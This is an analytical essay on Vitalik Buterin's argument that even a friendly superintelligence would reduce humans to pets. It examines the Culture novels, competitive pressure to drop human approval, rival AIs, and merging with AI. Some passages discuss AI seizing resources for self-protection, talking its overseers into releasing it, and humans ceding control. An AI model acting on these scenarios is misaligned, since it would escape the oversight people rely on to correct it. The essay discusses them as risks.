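# Vitalik Buterin's argument that a friendly superintelligence would leave humans as pets

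## Buterin's 2023 essay and its picture of humans as pets

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that people might survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, live comfortably under it, and still lose something they ought to want. Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Buterin thought that even a kind superintelligence would probably end up running the world, and that humans would then have roughly the standing of household pets, healthy and entertained but without a say in anything that matters. To avoid this, he proposed using technology to raise human mental powers and eventually merging people with AI. The argument fills only a few pages of the long essay.

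### The occasion

Buterin created Ethereum when he was 19, and by 2023 it was the world's second most valuable blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company or government runs), as Roberts (2023) recounts in the *Fortune* column *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. He had since begun writing about technology and how to govern it, and two events that autumn drew him into the argument over AI.

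In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and about markets as the way to build it. Buterin agreed with much of it. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars caused only temporary declines, and argued that delaying technology by a decade does great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit would not lead in good directions unless people deliberately chose them.

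Then, on 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff signed a petition threatening to leave, and on 21 November the company announced a deal for his return, according to *Defensive Accelerationism*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A columnist at the crypto outlet Unchained attributed the fight largely to a split between effective altruists, many of whom fear an AI catastrophe, and effective accelerationists, and read Buterin's essay as a reply to it. Buterin drew the lesson that too many plans for saving the world rely on giving power to small groups like OpenAI's board, which had made a momentous decision based on secret information and would not explain it.

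Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible. Its best-known voice is Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic and posted under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". Buterin shared the movement's impatience with slow drug approvals but not its enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to him to require believing that the strongest power would reliably be one of the good guys. He and Verdon still disagreed in 2026, when they debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

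Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and prefers those that work without a powerful central authority. His examples include vaccines and clean indoor air against pandemics, infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, more secure computers, and tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from opposing political camps approve them. Buterin remarked that this programme, which made the essay famous, did not yet address "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI, and so did not answer the pet problem.

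### Three worries about AI

In the part of the essay on AI, Buterin first says he thinks AI may belong with events much rarer than new inventions, such as humans surpassing monkeys, because it is a new type of mind that could overtake ours. Many people instead group it with the printing press and the aeroplane, which upset the existing order and turned out well. He then gives three reasons to fear AI.

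One possible outcome is extinction. Gathering resources and protecting itself would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and humans live among those resources and could pose a threat. Nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that holds up in unexpected situations. In 2023 Buterin put the chance of an outcome as terrible as extinction at around 10 per cent. In an interview the following year with Rob Wiblin of the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, he put it at 8 or 9 per cent.

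Another is permanent dictatorship. Old empires could not watch everyone, and their rulers depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. Buterin fears that AI surveillance and robot armies remove these limits, so that a political elite of 500 people, "or even a 5-person board", could control a whole country, and a regime with worldwide reach could stay in power indefinitely.

The pet outcome comes between these two in the essay, under a heading about whether we would want to live in a superintelligent future if we survive. It differs from extinction because everybody survives and the AI means well. It also differs from dictatorship, in which a human uses AI to rule other humans, because no human holds power.

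A remedy for one danger can leave another untouched. If researchers learned to build an AI that reliably cared for people, the fear of extinction by AI would largely go away, but the pet outcome might become more likely, because people would be happiest to leave a trustworthy AI in charge. If many owners had AIs instead, with no AI much stronger than the rest, that might prevent a dictatorship. Buterin calls this arrangement polytheistic AI. He doubts that the balance would last, and adds that humans would still be pets even if it did.

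Buterin called the outcome in which humans become pets "an attractor that is very hard to escape", meaning that things drift toward it from many starting points. He thought so partly because he expected that any arrangement in which humans give orders to superintelligent machines would break down. He did not put a probability on the outcome.

### The best future anyone could name

Buterin arrived at the comparison with pets through fiction. He found most depictions of a future with AI unappealing, so he asked people for one, from science fiction or elsewhere, that contained superintelligent AI and that people would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Buterin does not report whom he asked or how many answered, but this hardly matters because his aim was to look for flaws in the best case that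 admirers of a friendly superintelligence could offer.

Banks also described the Culture outside his novels, in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that K. MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup at his request. About thirty trillion people live thinly scattered through the galaxy, most of them on enormous artificial habitats and others on starships. Material goods are not scarce, manners take the place of laws, and work is close to a hobby. Genetic engineering has given nearly everyone better health, somewhat higher intelligence, the power to switch off pain, and glands that release mood-altering drugs on command without side effects. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and usually the large habitats.

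People in the Culture usually live for 350 to 400 years. Buterin guesses that this is because they get bored after about 400 years, but Banks says the Culture regards death as part of life and as giving life its shape. Anyone who prefers biological immortality may have it.

Buterin grants that all this is pleasant, but objects that the Minds are "completely in charge" and that humans appear in the stories only as their pawns. He quotes at length from Gavin Leech's essay "Against the Culture", which argues that the humans are not the protagonists, since even those who seem to be doing large and serious things turn out to be acting for an AI. A person can still tell the Mind not to catch them if they fall off the cliff they are climbing, or delete the backups of their mind so that the risk is real. They can also leave for some less free civilisation, or join Contact, the branch of the Culture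 that deals with other societies, and spread freedom there.

Leech allows one partial exception, Zakalwe, who matters because he can do immoral things that the Minds do not want to do. Banks's comments in an interview with the magazine Strange Horizons make even that exception look weak. He described the Culture as willing to use people like Zakalwe for its "dirty but justified work", which means Zakalwe is still carrying out someone else's plan.

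Leech supports Buterin on who runs the Culture, but also gives some reason to think that most of its inhabitants would not much mind. The passage Buterin quotes includes another critic's line, that the Minds do not need the humans "and yet the humans need to be needed". Leech disputes this, saying that only a small number of people need that, or need it badly enough to give up the comforts. Buterin does not reply to Leech's remark.

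Buterin also argues that even the "meaningful" human roles in the novels are a stretch. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds do not do everything themselves, and found its answers underwhelming. A chatbot's poor answer in 2023 proves little, and Banks had given a better one in 1994. He wrote that people who have abolished hunger and disease would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, and that they need Contact's good works "to let them feel vicariously useful". This comes close to conceding Buterin's point, because it explains why humans need the work but leaves open whether the work requires them. The online essay *The Culture novels as a dystopia* concludes more harshly that the secret missions of Special Circumstances, a section within Contact, are a sham, since the Minds could build avatars that would outperform every human agent in the books.

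Banks had also used the word "pets", writing that humans are unnecessary for running a starship and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He put drones, which are machines of roughly human intelligence, in the same position. Being a pet in the Culture therefore depends on how far one's abilities fall short of a Mind's, regardless of what one is made of.

His account of politics is harder to square with Buterin's reading, because humans vote even on decisions as large as going to war, which pets cannot do. Anyone may propose a referendum on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Nothing is compulsory. When war with a civilisation called the Idirans approached, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral and split away.

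It is less clear how much the citizens' votes matter. Machines usually carry out what the citizens decide, with humans taking turns as liaison officers, and on a ship even the most arrogant Mind will "at least pretend to listen" to its guests' suggestions. Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed "and very short". His notes support Buterin's description of life aboard ship, but only partly support it for the Culture as a whole. There, "completely in charge" may describe how things work in practice, but it omits the citizens' formal right to vote.

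The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected before Buterin did, writing in *Amputation of Destiny* in 2008 that "the problem with the Culture is the Minds". He objected to the Minds being there at all, even if everyone's health, wealth and freedom were the same without them. He expressly set aside the complaint that Minds meddle with people and use them as pawns, which better laws might fix.

Buterin generalizes from the Culture, arguing that it seems very hard to have a friendly world dominated by superintelligent AI in which humans are "anything other than pets". Banks's novels cannot establish that claim alone, but they can show that humans are pets in the future people most often recommended to Buterin. That is some evidence for the claim, because a novelist wants to give human characters something important to do. If Banks came up mostly with errands for Minds, important work for humans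 may be hard to find. To show that a real future would go this way, Buterin needs an argument about competition and control, which he makes separately.

### What "pet" means

Buterin never defines "pet", but his meaning is fairly clear from the contrast he draws. He wants a future in which people are "not just pets, but actually retain meaningful agency over the world". A pet outcome is therefore one in which humans live well under superintelligent AI but no longer decide anything that matters to the course of the world. Buterin already grants that these humans would be happy and long-lived, so saying so does not contradict him.

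A pet in Buterin's sense can still have personal freedom. Citizens of the Culture choose where to live, what to study, which sex to be and whether to leave. A well-treated cat also chooses where to sleep and when to go out, but it has no influence over whether the family moves house. By "meaningful agency", Buterin means influence over the world at large, beyond choices among one's own comforts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked Wiblin whether humans after superintelligence would be "relegated to being video game characters".

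The definition doesn't specify whose agency counts. Hardly anyone today has much individual influence over the course of the world, so if lacking it made someone a pet, most of us would be pets already. The contrast Buterin needs is easiest to see for humanity as a whole, because humans now decide on wars, laws and research, and in the pet outcome they no longer would.

### How readers took it

The essay pleased both sides of a bitter argument over AI. Wiblin told Buterin that it might be the only thing ever to win approving retweets from both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the danger of AI. Buterin explained that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that the effort to prevent this will produce a totalitarian world government. Wiblin also suggested, more cynically, that everyone liked the essay because it had not chosen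 a side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by suggesting what to build than by arguing over whether AI development should go faster or slower.

The essay inspired a programme for defensive technology at Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford had co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. The programme offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

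The pet scenario got much less attention than d/acc. The Center for AI Safety covered extinction, state control and the list of defensive technologies, but left out the pet outcome. The crypto news site BeInCrypto ran the story under the headline *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach*. In *Fortune*, Roberts gave the idea one clause, about humans ending up "as pets to machine overlords", which makes the AI sound much less friendly than the one Buterin imagined. These are only a handful of early notices, but the pattern is easy to understand, since d/acc gave engineers something they could start working on, while the pet passage raised a problem.

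Two days after the essay appeared, the scientist Michael Nielsen published a commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), that reproduced the Culture passage and answered it. Nielsen distrusted arguing from fiction, because the quality of a story is a poor guide to its truth. That is a reason not to rely on Banks on either side of the argument. Nielsen's other point is more awkward for Buterin. Forces much larger than any person already dominate us, Nielsen wrote, and anyone who justifies building advanced AI by saying that China might do it first "has already ceded a lot of agency to a superhuman entity". This suggests that the agency Buterin wants to protect was smaller to begin with than the word "pets" implies.

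## Why a friendly superintelligence might end human control, and whether that would be bad

Buterin's case for expecting the pet outcome takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2023 essay. It rests on four claims:

1. A human giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be less intelligent than the machine and would have less information.
2. Wherever there is competition, civilisations in which humans take a back seat will outperform those in which humans insist on control.
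3. The machines could talk their way out of human control anyway.
4. Having many rival AIs would not help, because one may pull far ahead, and because humans would be pets even if none did.

Buterin calls the pet outcome an attractor because of these claims, and none of them requires a hostile AI. If a friendly AI makes better decisions than people do, and competition rewards those who let it decide, human control can end without anyone seizing it.

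### 1. Humans would give worse orders

Buterin's example is Star Trek, where the starships' computers and the android Data take orders from ordinary humans. He thinks this could not last. At best, he can imagine it as a stage lasting about a decade, after which computers would run the starships entirely and builders would stop including large hallways, artificial gravity and climate control.

Humans would almost by definition be less intelligent and less informed than a superintelligence. It is less obvious that they would therefore lose control, because people often direct others who know more than they do. A patient can refuse an operation, and a minister with no training in economics can overrule economists.

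But the patient can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, while no human could give a useful one on a superintelligence's plans, so it would have to come from another AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed roughly this, with people using AI to monitor AI and keeping the trustworthy systems ahead of the others. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Barak also thinks that we would quickly lose control on the current path, and he knows of no good way to impose the limit on the pace of progress that his proposal needs. Humans could therefore conceivably stay in command of a superintelligence, but they would have to trust one AI's report about another.

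### 2. Competition would favour those who let go

Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. For that AI, waiting a day for a human to approve a decision would be like a person waiting nearly three years. A rival that drops the approval step avoids the delay. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if any competition remained, the winners would be those willing to hand all their decisions to the machines.

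Some people in the industry think something like this is already happening. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that betting on advanced AI had for decades been the best predictor of any organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goal. This is one insider's impression, but it describes the mechanism Buterin has in mind.

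Nielsen objected that chess is very competitive and computers play it vastly better than people, yet humans remain in control of the game and computers show no sign of taking over the world championship. He thought Buterin's argument had some truth but "a narrower scope than it seems".

Chess tournaments remain contests between people because organisers bar computers. The example therefore shows that competition need not push people out where they write the rules and can enforce them. We could protect sport this way, and perhaps courts and elections. The example applies much less to opposing armies, or to companies in rival countries, because no referee can disqualify the side that lets its machines decide. It also has little bearing on whether an AI would try to take control, since a chess program only chooses moves.

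A referee between countries would make the chess example apply more widely. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's later views, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) called for international coordination to govern advanced AI and compared it to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto whatever threatens its interests, and that these members include the United States and China, the two countries racing hardest to develop AI.

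Buterin worries instead that an international body strong enough to build or control superintelligence would in effect become a world government, and perhaps a permanent tyranny. His argument from competition therefore depends partly on a choice to let the competition continue. Ending it would remove much of the pressure to give up control, but he thinks the usual ways of doing so are too dangerous.

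### 3. The machines could talk their way free

Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He asks whether you could persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free if you had a long time to talk. He says he hasn't run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is "a strong yes".

The adult in this story need not be malicious. An adult who loved the child might want the paper signed even more, after watching the child choose sweets for dinner and run into the road. A friendly superintelligence could want to be free of our orders for the same reason, if it saw us making mistakes it could prevent.

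The kinds of safeguards that protect children from manipulation might not protect humans from a superintelligence. The law limits what children can sign, and other adults can step in when somebody tries to take advantage of them. Humans could similarly ensure that no single person had the power to release an AI. But the safeguards for children work because the guardian is about as clever as the person doing the persuading. A committee of humans facing a superintelligence would be more like a committee of eight-year-olds, which is harder to persuade than one child but perhaps not hard enough. Humans would need a guardian about as clever as the superintelligence, and that would have to be another AI.

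### 4. Many AIs would not keep humans in charge

One alternative to a single all-powerful AI is polytheistic AI, in which many owners have many rival AIs. Buterin can see the appeal, and told 80,000 Hours that this would be preferable under any political theory drawn from human history. But he doubts that it would last, because of how the AIs might grow.

Suppose one AI starts 10 per cent ahead of its rival, with capabilities of 1.1 and 1 on some scale. If both double every year, which is exponential growth, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. Now suppose that more capable AIs are better at improving themselves, so that each year an AI's capability is multiplied by one plus its current level. Growth is then faster than exponential, and the lead widens.

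| Year | Leader and rival, both doubling | Ratio | Leader and rival, growth speeding up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.2 and 2 | 1.10 | 2.31 and 2 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 4.4 and 4 | 1.10 | 7.65 and 6 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 8.8 and 8 | 1.10 | 66.1 and 42 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 17.6 and 16 | 1.10 | 4,437 and 1,806 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 35.2 and 32 | 1.10 | 19.7 million and 3.3 million | 6.03 |

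These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If capability x grows at the rate k·xᵖ, its percentage growth rate is k·xᵖ⁻¹. When p is 1, both AIs grow by the same percentage and the ratio between them stays fixed. When p is above 1, the leader grows by a larger percentage and pulls away, and when p is below 1, the rival catches up. Whether the leader pulls away therefore depends largely on whether improvements make further improvements easier or harder to find, and Buterin offers no measurement of this. He presents runaway growth as a possibility that a plan for balance would have to withstand.

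He thought the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as discovering nanotechnology or a way to increase computing power a hundredfold. Whoever made the discovery first could use it to find the other big improvements before anyone else. He compared the hope for balance to expecting a field of racehorses to stay roughly within sight of each other.

Buterin also has experience trying to keep power spread out. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs, and its community does not want any one of them to control more than half of the network. The share held by the most popular, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45. That is encouraging, but he stresses that people had to coordinate deliberately to achieve it, and that many ordinary markets drift toward monopoly. He argues that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nothing could restore the balance of power if it were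 lost.

Buterin adds that a stable balance would still leave humans as pets. He doesn't argue for this separately, but it follows from his earlier points about orders and competition. Suppose a thousand people each own a superintelligent AI. Owners who overrule their AI will usually make worse decisions and fall behind owners who defer to theirs. Eventually the AIs run the world and the owners live on the proceeds. The balance would protect people from a single tyrant, which is valuable, but it would leave them little to decide.

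### Whether people have much control to lose

Nielsen also objects to the argument's conclusion, saying that forces larger than any human being already dominate us. He cites William Whyte's book *The Organization Man*, about people shaped by the organisations they work for, and adds that it sometimes makes sense to think of the system as what is really acting. The AI race is a good example. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed a feeling of helplessness among people building AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

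This is a good objection to any version of Buterin's argument that assumes each of us now steers the world. It is weaker against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, because companies and states are made of people, who can refuse to go along. In discussing war, Buterin points out that individuals have prevented nuclear war by not following procedure, and that individuals helped to open the Berlin Wall. If AIs did all the work of a government or an army, nobody inside it would be left to refuse. Nielsen has shown that human control is already partial, but losing what remains would still be a large change.

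Buterin's conclusion is strongest in a world where superintelligent AIs exist, rivals compete with no one to enforce rules between them, and people can check one machine only by asking another. He has not shown that we must end up in that world, and "very hard to escape" seems too strong for a world with enforceable limits on what AIs may decide. But the most powerful countries have no such limits between them, and without them I expect the drift he describes.

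### What Buterin has said since

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and the world reaches either utopia or annihilation by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but questioned whether a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone as easily as the scenario describes. He concluded that engineered diseases, hacking and superhuman persuasion were each far from certain to work.

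Buterin has become less confident that persuasion would succeed against people who have their own AI to help them. This is a different situation from his 2023 story, in which the eight-year-old was alone with the adult. In 2025 he wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own computers and is "explicitly loyal to them", which is like giving the child an adult of its own. These people would still be relying on an AI's judgement about which other AIs to believe.

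Buterin's view of rival AIs has changed more. In 2023 he feared that the strongest AI would pull so far ahead that the others could never catch up. In a passage from his 2025 reply that Kokotajlo quotes, he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against engineered disease in the same time. This argument holds only if the second-strongest AI is not hopelessly far behind.

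Kokotajlo thought it probably would be. He feared that a six-month lead would be too large to overcome, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that six months may not matter much because building physical infrastructure takes years. Abram Demski doubted that having many leading companies would be enough to help, since even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

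Buterin returned to the subject in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published in late November 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people at a reckless AI company should quit and warn the world. Scott Alexander opposes it and wants to leave room for what he calls plan C. In Buterin's summary, the companies that care most about safety race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, work on making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

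Buterin's objection is mainly moral. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. Racing ahead because "we are the good guys" fails that test, since every side believes this about itself. One can hold this view and still think a decisive lead is entirely possible, and the plan is more worrying if it could work.

I think he has mostly changed his emphasis. In 2023 he already opposed giving a small group decisive power and thought that a balance would take deliberate effort. He now argues harder for that effort and seems more hopeful that it could keep people alive. But people kept safe by the second-strongest AI are safe in much the way pets are, and the claims about worse orders and competition are as strong as before.

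### Would it be bad to be a pet?

Buterin's argument also depends on the claim that losing control would be bad for people who are healthy, safe and entertained. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin wasn't convinced. He said he had enjoyed childhood without understanding what the adults were doing, and could imagine adjusting to a future in which humanity had finished its work and could play indefinitely.

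Buterin admitted that people differ on this, but said many would clearly rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. As evidence, he pointed to people with ten million dollars or more who could pay to live like kings but keep trying to do bigger things instead of retiring. Wiblin answered that such people get far more attention than the many who are happy with a quiet family life, and suggested looking at polls.

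Wiblin seems right about the evidence, because the rich who keep working are an unusual group. Some of them may want status or company more than influence over the world, so a pleasant enough AI-run society could satisfy them. Buterin's better point is his question about how people's feelings would change if they could never have an impact again. Someone who never votes may still object to losing the vote. A quiet life that people choose and can leave is different from one they have no alternative to, and humans kept as pets would permanently have no alternative.

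People can also think the pet outcome is bad and still accept it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule us all. He said that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that this way of thinking was not unusual.

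In the deliberate version of this handover, humans let AI take charge in the hope that it will govern well. Some supporters want this for its own sake. Teslo quotes Alexander as writing that if we had a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared our values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She reads this as support for a deliberate handover. The lab employee would presumably take a better option if there were one, whereas Alexander, on her reading, thinks a trustworthy enough AI would be the better option.

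Teslo rejects both. She objects that humans would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" they no longer direct, which is almost exactly Buterin's pet outcome. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, how people would remain useful to one another, and when most of humanity agreed to live that way. She also doubts we could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Even someone who would be happy as a pet has reason to worry about that, because a mistake would be very hard to reverse once the AI was in charge.

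The consent question seems to me the strongest of these. If Wiblin would enjoy a second childhood and Teslo would hate it, a handover decides for both of them. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. If that is roughly right, a small group with unusual views would be choosing for everyone else.

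Some people's dislike is more immediate. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes feeling it while reading about futures run by loving, paternalistic AIs. He also felt it when a friend had Claude, Anthropic's AI, optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend got a world record without having to become good at anything. Zhou's feeling, though not an argument, is some evidence of how people would experience a world in which most achievements were like that.

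### Is there anything better on offer?

By late November the heads of the AI companies had joined the dispute. Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In the same report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk repeats his old prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but Williams thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing.

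Mowshowitz thought the report's wording uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI when they let it write code. This differs from a handover because a programmer can take the work back. Buterin's argument from competition suggests how such delegation might become a handover, as taking the work back puts people at a growing disadvantage until nobody can do it and still compete.

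Mowshowitz does not like handover, but he thinks most of its opponents have no alternative to propose. Except for not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He writes that most AI companies and their leaders know people do not want handover, but they have no better solution and hope that somebody, perhaps the AIs, will think of one.

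The lab employee compared life as a pet with extinction. If those are the only choices, it is reasonable to choose life as a pet, and Buterin could agree without contradicting anything he has said. But the employee also said that we cannot stop superintelligence from arriving. If that is wrong, the comparison leaves out the option Mowshowitz prefers.

Buterin has some sympathy with halting advanced AI development. In 2023 he ran small polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. He asked about three possible monopolists on each platform. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them. He wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing a few companies to do it.

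Buterin doesn't expect a ban to hold forever, though. He thinks someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group with a few powerful chips. He told 80,000 Hours that delay gives us more time, and that we need to know what we want to use it for. He said that if superintelligence is going to run the world either way, the question is whether it will be AI or human superintelligence.

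## Merging with AI: the steps Buterin proposes

Buterin wants people to be part of any superintelligence that runs the world. In the 2023 essay he proposes building AI that works more and more closely with human minds, until the two merge. He called this "a happy path", with a question mark after it, and said he had heard of the idea only recently. He turned to it because two better-known plans for living with superintelligence did not satisfy him.

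### The plans he found wanting

One plan is for a single international body to build the most advanced AI while everyone else holds back. Buterin's example is MAGIC, a proposed "multinational AGI consortium". AGI means AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. A longer-term version is the "pivotal act", a single action by an AI that leaves humans in charge of a safer world. Buterin fears that such a body would become a world government, and he doubts that people would trust anyone with so much power.

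His evidence is that majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly in all nine polls, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. Buterin thought this agreement made up for the small size of each poll. It does make chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's Twitter followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose centralised solutions. That leaning could have skewed all nine polls in the same direction. The polls also left out the option of many groups developing AI at once, so they don't show how many people would prefer that to a delay.

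The other plan, polytheistic AI, is to let many groups develop AI. Buterin thinks this would be unstable and that, even if it lasted, it would leave humans as pets.

### From image editing to uploading

Buterin starts with AI image generators, most of which in 2023 took one instruction from a person and did the rest themselves. He would prefer an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist or the AI makes a draft and both then improve it. The AI does most of the drawing, but the person keeps deciding what the picture should be. He tried Photoshop's own AI tool and found that it took getting used to but worked quite well.

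He still held this view in August 2025. According to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he preferred models that people can edit and steer over agents that work alone, and he wanted a brain-computer interface that would sense his reactions while an AI generated something.

The Open Agency Architecture applies a similar idea to larger tasks. It splits an AI "mind" into separate components for interpreting the outside world, making plans and carrying them out, with feedback from a variety of people between them. Suppose a city used such a system to prevent floods. One component would read the river gauges, another would propose several plans, and a third would run the pumps and barriers. Engineers could question the readings, and the council could choose among the plans before the system carried one out. People would do little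 of the work, but the system could not act on its readings without them.

Buterin thinks almost everyone could agree on tools like these, but he doesn't think they are enough. He argues that no group of people "using tools with their hands" could hold its own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster.

Buterin's next step is to connect the brain to the computer. He says brain-computer interfaces would cut the time for a two-way exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. They would also greatly reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to find facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan.

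He described a more gradual route in a podcast interview, Sina's *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world* (2024). He placed brain-computer interfaces at one end of a spectrum of how quickly the brain and the computer can respond to each other.

| Way of working | Time for one exchange | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent working alone | Hours | Sets a goal and waits |
| Written prompt | About 30 seconds | Gives an instruction and judges the result |
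| Editing with keyboard and mouse | Hundreds of milliseconds | Corrects the work as it takes shape |
| Eye tracking | Shorter still | Guides the computer partly by looking |
| Brain-computer interface | Milliseconds | Guides the computer by thinking |

Buterin includes eye tracking among the steps, even though it only tracks muscle movement, because the eyes are more closely connected to the brain than the hands are and move with less conscious effort. The next steps are devices that read the brain from outside the skull, and then implanted chips. He regretted that the implants were much more powerful. Ideally, he says, you could multiply eight-digit numbers in your head, or know a town's population as easily as you know which country you come from.

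In *A Conversation with Vitalik*, a November 2024 interview in Chinese with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, Buterin observes that the two halves of a human brain do not exchange an especially large amount of information. A fast enough connection between a brain and a computer might therefore make the computer truly part of the person. But the amount is still large by the standards of today's devices. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the halves of the brain, while Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes.

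Buterin also wants to improve the brain itself through biology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the essay was meant to support things like genetically engineering humans to be more intelligent. The machine would still do the same share of the work, but people would be better able to direct it. This would be slow if it meant altering embryos, which take about two decades to grow into adults.

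The last step is uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer instead of a brain. A human mind could then run at a machine's speed, so it would no longer slow the machine down. Buterin also likes uploading because someone with a continuous backup could survive a bomb by restarting on another server, and could travel to the stars in a probe whose acceleration would crush a human body. He told Sina that he would much rather see the universe filled with fast-thinking minds that remember being born in a particular city than with robots that are not conscious.

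In that conversation he put the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, between 2030 and 2200 with 95 per cent confidence, with a middle estimate of around 2060. The sequence looks much more practical over 35 years than over five. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he could be totally wrong about the path and that we should probably explore about ten paths at once.

### What he hopes to gain

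Buterin favors merging mainly because he thinks it would let humans keep meaningful agency, since human minds would make the important decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that merging addresses the risks of extinction and dictatorship as well as the risk of humans becoming pets.

He also thinks it could be a safer way to develop AI. If people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to act against human values. This argument applies to the image editor and the flood system as well as to implants and uploading, provided the people giving feedback understand what they are approving.

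His other two reasons are about persuading developers and the public. Buterin saw the AI safety movement's main message to developers as "you should just stop", while effective accelerationists told them they were already heroes. Merging gives developers something to build, possibly at a profit. He also thinks the public would accept it more readily than a call to pause AI that offers no other way forward. Nielsen found this "pretty compelling" but wasn't sure it was compelling enough, because markets pay too little for safety. He noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

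In 2024 Buterin added a political argument for a large brain-interface industry. People who build AI naturally tend to believe that AI is good. A large brain-interface industry would create another group of rich and influential people, with an interest in arguing that AI fully separate from humans is the dangerous kind. The point about incentives is clever, but these companies would also have reason to play down the dangers of their own products.

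### The dangers, and who should build it

Buterin concedes that some of these steps are irreversible and that they could give powerful people even more of an advantage. Brain-computer interfaces are also dangerous because they involve "literally reading and writing to people's minds". *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses similar worries about privacy, autonomy and inequality, and adds that implants for enhancement raise basic questions about what a conscious self is.

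Buterin replies that all these problems are worse with superintelligent AIs that act independently of humans. He also points out that a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, since some people can't use ChatGPT. That comparison seems too mild, because someone without ChatGPT can start using it tomorrow, while getting an implant requires brain surgery.

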